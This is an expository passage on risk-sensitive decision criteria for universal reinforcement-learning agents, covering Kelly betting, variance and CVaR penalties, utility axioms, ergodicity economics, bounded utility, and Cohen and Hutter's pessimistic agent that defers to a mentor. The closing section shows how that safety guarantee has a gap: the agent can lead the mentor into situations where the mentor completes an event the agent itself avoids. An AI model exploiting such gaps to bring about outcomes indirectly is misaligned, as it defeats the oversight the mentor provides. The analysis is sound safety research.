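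### Betting on a favourable coin

The growth criterion suits an agent whose gains and losses multiply. Suppose a bettor starts with one unit of wealth and bets at even money on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Staking everything on heads multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 per round, more than any other stake. After 20 rounds, expected wealth is about 38 units. But the bettor is ruined unless all 20 flips land heads, which has a probability of 0.004% and leaves the bettor with about a million units.

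If the bettor always stakes a fraction $f$ of current wealth, the expected logarithmic growth per round is

$$g(f)=0.6\ln(1+f)+0.4\ln(1-f).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.6(1-f)=0.4(1+f)$, so the best stake is $f=0.2$. This is called the Kelly stake, after John Kelly, who published the criterion in 1956.

| Stake | Expected wealth after 20 rounds | Median wealth after 20 rounds | Logarithmic growth per round |
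|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.015 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.50 | 0.020 |
| 40% | 4.7 | 0.95 | −0.002 |
| 100% | 38 | 0 | −∞ |

With a stake of 40%, expected wealth grows by 8% per round, but the bettor's wealth shrinks towards zero in almost every run. The logarithm of wealth is a sum of independent terms, one per round, so its average per round converges almost surely to the expected value of each term, $g(f)$. The Kelly bettor therefore eventually overtakes anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stays ahead, with probability one.

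If the reward is the logarithm of each round's growth factor, maximising growth means maximising average reward. For a constant stake below 100%, the realised average converges to its expectation. Expected wealth is much higher than typical wealth because wealth multiplies from round to round, so a few extremely lucky runs account for most of the expectation.

### What the criteria do to a mixture agent

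The proof that the mixture policy is Pareto optimal needs only one property of expected reward: a policy's score in the mixture is the weighted average of its scores in the environments. Target probability has this property, since

$$P^\pi_\xi(X\ge c)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,P^\pi_\nu(X\ge c).$$

An agent that maximises its target probability in the mixture is therefore Pareto optimal for target probability. The proof also works for exponential utility and expected logarithmic growth, because both are expectations of a function of the outcome.

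The self-optimising theorem also carries over. Take a countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes and a target average $c$ that doesn't equal the best long-run average reward of any of them. For each lifetime $m$, let the agent maximise the probability, under the mixture, that its average reward reaches $c$. In every environment whose best long-run average exceeds $c$, the probability that the agent reaches the target tends to 1 as $m$ grows.

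The ordinary mixture policies can serve as the reference policies in the proof. Their realised average reward converges in probability to the best long-run average, so their probability of reaching any target below that average tends to 1, while no policy can keep the probability of reaching a higher target from tending to 0. The gap between their probability of reaching the target and the best achievable probability therefore vanishes in every environment, and the two inequalities of the 2002 proof extend this result to the agent that maximises target probability. The two kinds of agent do equally well in the limit, so any advantage of choosing by target probability is limited to finite lifetimes.

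#### Exponential utility and long lifetimes

With a fixed $\theta$, exponential utility makes a mixture agent extremely cautious over a long lifetime. Suppose a policy earns a million units in a million steps, except in one environment of weight 0.001, where it earns nothing. That environment alone contributes 0.001 to $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta X}]$, so for $\theta=0.02$ the certainty equivalent is at most $\ln(1000)/0.02$, or about 345 units. The agent would therefore prefer a guaranteed 400 units to this policy. The designer can avoid this by reducing $\theta$ as the lifetime $m$ grows, for example in proportion to $1/m$.

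#### A growth guarantee for every run

For logarithmic growth, the mixture agent has a guarantee that needs no probability at all. Suppose it can bet on either side of a coin at even money, and its bets don't influence the coin. If the mixture predicts heads with probability $p$, the growth-optimal stake on heads is $2p-1$, where a negative stake means a bet on tails. Heads then multiply its wealth by $2p$, and tails by $2(1-p)$. Either way, the factor is twice the probability that the mixture gave to the result. After the results $x_1,\dots,x_m$, a bettor who started with one unit has

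$$W_m=2^m\,\xi(x_1\dots x_m)\;\ge\;w_\mu\,2^m\,\mu(x_1\dots x_m).$$

After $m$ rounds, a Kelly bettor who knows the true probabilities has $2^m\mu(x_1\dots x_m)$. The informed bettor is therefore ahead by at most a factor of $1/w_\mu$ in every run. If $w_\mu=2^{-100}$, this factor is enormous, but it reduces logarithmic growth per round by at most $69/m$, which is 0.00007 for a million rounds. The bound depends on the bets not influencing the coin, so it doesn't extend to environments with traps.

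#### Variance

Variance does not average in this way. If two equally likely deterministic environments pay 0 and 100, the variance is zero in each of them but 2,500 in the mixture. In general,

$$\mathrm{Var}_\xi(X)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\mathrm{Var}_\nu(X)+\sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl(V^\pi_\nu-V^\pi_\xi\bigr)^2 .$$

The second term measures how much the policy's value differs between environments. A variance penalty on the mixture therefore also penalises the agent's ignorance of the true environment.

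This can make the agent choose a policy that is worse in one environment and better in none. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B always gives 1 in one environment and 0.5 in another, and the two environments are equally likely. Over 1,000 steps, pulling B gives a total reward of 1,000 or 500, with a mean of 750 and a variance of 62,500. With $\lambda=0.01$, B scores 125 and A scores 500. The agent therefore pulls A, although B is never worse and has no variance within either environment.

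#### Conditional value at risk and the worst case

Conditional value at risk can also break Pareto optimality, though the agent's choice may still be sensible. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and every policy earns 100 in the first. In the second, policy P always earns 10, while policy Q earns 9 in 10% of runs and 50 in the rest. Over the worst tenth of runs in each environment, the policies tie in the first, and P averages 10 to Q's 9 in the second. But the worst tenth of runs in the mixture is the worst fifth of runs in the second environment, where Q averages 29.5 and P averages 10, so the mixture agent chooses Q.

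The worst-case criterion does not use the weights. In the two-door class, opening a door at random scores best, because its expected average reward is ½ in both environments, while either fixed choice gives 0 in one of them. The agent's realised average is still either 0 or 1. In the class of all computable environments, the criterion is useless, because one environment always gives reward 0, so every policy has the same worst case.

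Strict pessimism can work poorly even in small environments. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites experiments from 2003 in which maximising the worst-case reward did more harm than good.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

A variance penalty can also make an agent abandon its own plan. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between two actions that give rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose the two possible first rewards are equally likely and $\lambda=3$.

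- Always taking the action that pays 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. The score is 0.75.
- Taking the action that pays the opposite of the first reward gives a total of 1 in every run. The score is 1.

At the start, the best plan is therefore to refuse the second reward after receiving the first. But once the agent has received a first reward of 1, no uncertainty remains, so both actions have zero variance. The action that gives another reward of 1 has the higher mean. If the agent applies its criterion again, it takes the second reward and departs from its plan.

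The penalty at the start covers differences between runs, including runs the agent later knows didn't happen. Conditional value at risk leads to the same kind of reversal, because the worst tenth of all runs may contain much more or less than a tenth of the runs still possible later.

Dynamic consistency is the requirement that preferences about the future fit together over time in this way. Pitis treats it as an axiom of rational planning in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An agent that maximises the expectation of a fixed function of its total reward meets the requirement if it remembers the reward it has received so far. With exponential utility it doesn't need to remember, because $e^{-\theta(\text{past}+\text{future})}$ is a product in which the past only contributes a constant factor.

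A designer who insists on a variance penalty can make the agent commit to its first plan. The agent will then sometimes refuse a reward, even though refusing doesn't benefit the current run, because this lowers the variance of total reward across possible runs.

### Does reward already include the attitude to risk?

One can object that all these criteria try to correct something that needs no correction. The objection has three premises:

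1. A rational agent's preferences between gambles satisfy the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.
2. If preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function whose expectation ranks all gambles in the same order.
3. The agent's total reward is this utility.

So expected reward already reflects the agent's attitude to risk. The spread of the reward is therefore not an additional flaw, and penalising it would distort the agent's preferences.

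For example, suppose someone values 40 euros for certain as much as an even chance of 100 euros or nothing. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0 and 100 euros have a utility of 1, then 40 euros have a utility of ½. An agent that receives these utilities as rewards is also indifferent between the two options. If it subtracts a variance penalty from its expected reward, it strictly prefers the 40 euros and no longer represents the person's preferences.

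#### The axioms

The second premise is a theorem, so any dispute must be about the other two. The axioms require that the agent can compare any two gambles (completeness), that its preferences contain no cycles (transitivity), and that any gamble ranked between two others is exactly as good as some mixture of those two (continuity). The fourth axiom, independence, requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportion doesn't change the agent's preference between them.

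Variance penalties violate the independence axiom. With $\lambda=0.01$, an even chance of 100 or 0 scores 25, the same as 25 for certain. Now suppose that, whichever option the agent picks, it gets 100 instead if a fair coin lands heads. The first option then scores about 56 and the second about 48, so the agent prefers the first, although independence requires it to stay indifferent.

Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint can violate independence too. Suppose a delivery company wants to maximise reward while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. Plan A earns a reward of 1 and uses 10 units, and plan B earns 2 and uses 12, so only A is permitted. Plan C earns 0 and uses 8. If the company uses C on half of its trips, it can use B on the other half and still average 10 units, so B is now better than A. This reversal doesn't seem irrational, which suggests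 that the first premise is less secure for goals that involve averages over many occasions.

#### From utility to a sum of rewards

Whether the third premise holds depends on what information the reward can use. If it can use the whole history, the four axioms are enough. Bowling and colleagues explain that one can define the reward at each step as the change in utility at that step, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the complete history. If the target is 60 units, for instance, the new reward is 1 at the step where the original total reaches 60 and 0 at all other steps. An agent that maximises the probability of reaching a target is thus an ordinary reward maximiser with a different reward. The environments of universal agents allow rewards that depend on the whole history.

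A fifth axiom is needed if the reward may depend only on the latest observation and action. Under this axiom, adding the same experience to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which acts as a discount. The five axioms hold exactly when a reward function and such a discount represent the preferences.

In the undiscounted case, this axiom excludes any aversion to spread in the total. Suppose an agent will get a total of 0 or 100, each with probability ½, and we can add 1 to either outcome. An agent that maximises the expected sum is indifferent between the two options, because the mean is 50.5 in both cases. Someone who dislikes spread would add the 1 to the 0, and can still satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, for example by maximising expected exponential utility. The objection therefore depends on an assumption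 about how rewards add up that isn't part of the theorem.

#### Two replies

The usual reply is that rewards in practice are often not utilities. Designers choose points, money or distance travelled because these are easy to measure, without checking that twice the points are worth twice as much. Some tasks also can't be expressed by any reward of the required form, which depends only on the current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved this for tasks in small environments in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021).

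One such task has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state, but either assignment of actions to states will do. If some reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both states is also optimal, although the task forbids it. This reply is weaker for universal agents, whose rewards may depend on the whole history, but it still applies when the designer has chosen a convenient reward.

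A guarantee for a single run can also be useful even if the reward is a perfect measure of utility, because someone who runs the agent once may want to know how likely a large loss is. They can't tell from the expected regret of 13.9 in the previous section's example that one run in a million loses 100,000 units. Knowing this need not change which policy they prefer, so wanting to know it is consistent with the axioms of utility theory.

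The objection therefore applies to adding a variance penalty to a reward that already measures utility, but not to bounds on realised reward, which Hutter asked for in 2002.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters has argued that economics relies too much on expectations. His programme, ergodicity economics, starts from the difference between an average over many parallel runs and an average over time within one run. A process is ergodic in this sense if the two averages are equal. Wealth under repeated betting isn't ergodic, as the 40% stake shows.

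*Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) applies the idea to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a lottery has an infinite expected payout but people will pay only a modest price for a ticket. The traditional solution replaces money with a utility that grows more slowly, whereas Peters replaces the expectation with the average growth rate over time and needs no utility function. He acknowledges that this requires the extra assumption that wealth changes multiplicatively, as if the person played the lottery repeatedly with everything they own at stake.

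With multiplicative changes, the growth rate is the average change in the logarithm of wealth. Maximising it therefore leads to the same choices as maximising expected logarithmic utility, the solution that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. Peters and Adamou discuss this connection in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018). The two sides can thus support the same 20% stake for different reasons.

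*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), by a mathematical economist, is much harsher. It criticises Peters for never defining the economic problem he wants to solve, and interprets his theory as a recommendation to maximise the growth rate of an investment. It also quotes Peters's statement that gamblers already know the result as Kelly's criterion and that his "modest contribution" is to frame it as a question of ergodicity.

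The growth rate doesn't determine what someone ought to want from a limited number of bets. Suppose a bettor's utility is $-1/W$, which makes losses weigh more heavily than logarithmic utility does. The best stake on the 60% coin is then about 10%. In the 6% of 20-round runs with eight wins or fewer, the Kelly bettor keeps at most 30% of the starting wealth. With exactly eight wins, the more cautious bettor keeps 61%. The cautious bettor will almost surely fall behind the Kelly bettor in the long run, but may reasonably accept this to reduce the risk of large losses over the next 20 rounds.

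Peters is right that an expectation can be very misleading about one long run, and the mathematics behind this is undisputed. Deriving a rule for every decision from it requires either logarithmic utility or a horizon so long that nearly all runs agree.

### Axioms for agents with given rewards

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, take the rewards as given and ask what rationality requires. They consider contracts that list a gain or loss for every possible event. A rational decision maker judges whether each contract is acceptable. It accepts any contract that can't result in a loss, as well as sums and positive multiples of contracts it accepts. It rejects the reverse of any contract it accepts, unless it is indifferent.

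They prove that such a decision maker must behave as if it assigned a probability to each event and accepted contracts with a positive expected reward. The condition on sums and multiples rules out aversion to risk. Anyone who accepts an even chance of winning 2 or losing 1 must also accept an even chance of winning 2 million or losing 1 million. This is reasonable if the numbers are utilities, but many people would refuse if they were euros. The theorem therefore derives the agent's probabilities from its choices, but assumes that the agent is neutral towards risk.

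The result implies that the mixture agent makes the rational choice for a class of environments. Each policy is a contract that is worth $V^\pi_\nu$ if $\nu$ is the true environment, and the rational choice is the policy that maximises a weighted sum of these values.

The paper also discusses relative reward, $V^\pi_\nu/V^*_\nu$, which is a policy's value as a share of the best achievable value in each environment. Suppose the best achievable values in two equally likely environments are 100 and 1. One policy earns 60 and 0, and another earns 50 and 1. The first has the higher expected reward, 30 against 25.5, but the second has the higher expected relative reward, 0.75 against 0.3. At the start, changing the weights on the environments can turn either criterion into the other. After the agent updates its beliefs, the two can lead to different decisions.

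Sunehag and Hutter later relaxed the axioms to permit optimism, which their 2012 agent used to explore. In a similar, older theory by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, an agent considers several probability distributions and maximises its lowest expected utility among them. The relaxed axioms allow the agent to maximise its highest expected utility instead.

Suppose three options have unknown returns in the intervals 0 to 0.3, 0.7 to 0.8, and 0.2 to 0.85. A pessimist chooses the second option, and so does an agent that regards every return within an interval as equally likely. An optimist chooses the third. No rational agent chooses the first option over the second, because the first option's best case is below the second's worst case. Agents that explore only to reduce uncertainty can make this choice, so the axioms exclude them. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning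 Agents* (2026) points out that the axioms also exclude many common algorithms, such as those that occasionally take a random action.

For environments with traps, Sunehag and Hutter suggest combining pessimism and optimism. The agent first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment in its class, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In the two-door example, the first step rules out both doors, so the agent has to consider them again.

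### Unbounded utility

An agent with a very large environment class needs a limit on utility, whatever its attitude to risk. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers agents that give every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower bound. If the utility of what the agent observes has no upper limit and a program can find observations of arbitrarily high utility, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, so the agent has no way to compare policies.

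The proof uses a function $B(n)$, defined as the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs in a fixed list outputs. $B(n)$ exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many $n$. For each $n$, some environment reproduces the agent's history so far, runs the program that outputs $B(n)$, and then shows the agent observations with a utility of at least $B(n)$. The probability of this environment shrinks no faster than a computable function of $n$, so for infinitely many $n$ the utility is large enough that the environment adds at least 1 to the expected utility. These environments provide this utility whatever the agent does, so the sum diverges for every policy.

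*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proved in a related setting that expected utility converges for a computable utility function exactly when the function is bounded. AIXI's usual criterion converges because a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 is bounded. The expected logarithm of wealth may not converge if some environments can multiply wealth without limit, because the logarithm is then unbounded.

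De Blanc lists several remedies, including a smaller environment class, and regards bounded utility as perhaps the simplest. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports an independent argument for bounds by Robert Aumann. If utility were unbounded, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would be good enough to make the gamble better than a long and happy life, even if losing meant something terrible.

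### AIXI with other utility functions

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from sums of rewards to any continuous utility function of the history. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of the history determines the utility almost exactly. With finitely many possible actions and observations, every such function is bounded, so de Blanc's problem doesn't arise.

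Continuity also ensures that an optimal policy exists. It excludes Hutter's earlier example of an agent that can always improve its single reward by waiting one more step. It permits discounted sums, exponential utility of a discounted sum and the probability of reaching a target within $m$ steps. It excludes the long-run average reward, because no initial part of a run restricts that average.

The extension has to handle programs in AIXI's mixture that stop producing output after finitely many steps, because they can make the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to less than 1. Many researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth and Hutter propose to interpret it as ignorance. The agent then considers every probability distribution that fills the gap and takes the lowest expected utility among them. This minimum is called a Choquet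 integral.

If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two interpretations give the same value. The worst possibility after a program stops is a reward of 0 forever, which is also what a dead agent receives. AIXI's standard value therefore already includes a worst-case assumption about what happens after a program stops.

The interpretations can differ if 0 is not a possible reward. In one example, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction with probability ½ before the reward arrives. The weights are $2^{-k}$. If the ending means death, always taking action 2 has a value of ⅔, less than the value of 1 for always taking action 1. If the ending means ignorance, the worst possible continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step. This adds another ⅔, so action 2 has a value of 4/3 and is the better choice.

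Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. One practical advantage of the worst-case reading is that a program can approximate the resulting values from below for suitable utility functions.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter use the worst case to give an agent a high-probability guarantee against disasters its designers can't describe. At each step, the agent lists environments in order of their current weight until the total exceeds a fraction $\beta$, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy with the highest minimum value over the listed environments. Ignoring the remaining environments avoids the problem that some computable environment is always hopeless.

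Such an agent explores very little, so it can let a mentor choose the action. To decide whether to defer, it draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0.

Like the earlier agent Mentee, it does at least as well as its mentor in the limit, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. Both results hold with probability one if the discount is geometric and the agent's beliefs cover the true environment and the mentor's policy. They concern expected future reward, and neither includes a convergence rate.

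#### The guarantee about new events

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be any event that the agent can recognise from its history and latest action within certain limits on computing time and memory. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w_\mu},$$

the agent never takes an action that makes $E$ happen for the first time. The mentor may still do so. Here $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event.

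The proof introduces a second environment, $\mu_E$, which behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and pays 0 forever afterwards.

1. As long as $E$ has not happened, the two environments assign the same probability to everything the agent sees. The weight of $\mu_E$ therefore stays at $c_E$ times the weight of $\mu$.
2. By Doob's inequality, the weight of $\mu$ stays above $(1-\beta)/c_E$ forever, with at least the probability stated in the theorem. The weight of $\mu_E$ then stays above $1-\beta$.
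3. The environments the agent leaves out weigh less than $1-\beta$ in total, so $\mu_E$ is always on its list.
4. Any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses an action with a higher worst-case value or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.

Under the dogmatic prior, the same kind of threat could trap the agent in a poor policy. Here, the mentor shows the agent which actions are safe, so the agent can still perform as well as the mentor.

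The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If $c_E=0.001$ and $w_\mu=0.01$, $\beta$ has to be at least 0.9999995 to keep the failure probability to at most 5%. If the true environment instead starts with a weight of $2^{-100}$, $1-\beta$ has to be at most about $4\times10^{-35}$. Cohen and Hutter say that the mentor can act alone for a while at the start, which may raise the weight of the true environment considerably before the agent takes over.

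The pessimist is not asymptotically optimal, since an agent that is strongly optimal in the full class has to try everything, including actions that destroy it. If a mentor always pulls a lever that pays 0.5, the theorems don't require the pessimist to ever try a lever that pays more.

#### Who takes the last step

The agent can nevertheless outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. The agent learns to choose heads more than half of the time, however pessimistic it is. An observer watching its actions will therefore almost surely become 99% certain that they don't come from a fair coin.

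The safety theorem applies to the observer's certainty, which is itself an event. This event happens with probability one, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent very probably doesn't take the action that completes it. Together, the two theorems imply that the mentor very probably completes it, through an ordinary coin flip in a situation the agent's earlier choices helped create. The guarantee covers only the action that makes the event happen, so it protects against a disaster only if the mentor would also avoid that disaster in the unusual situations the agent may lead it into.
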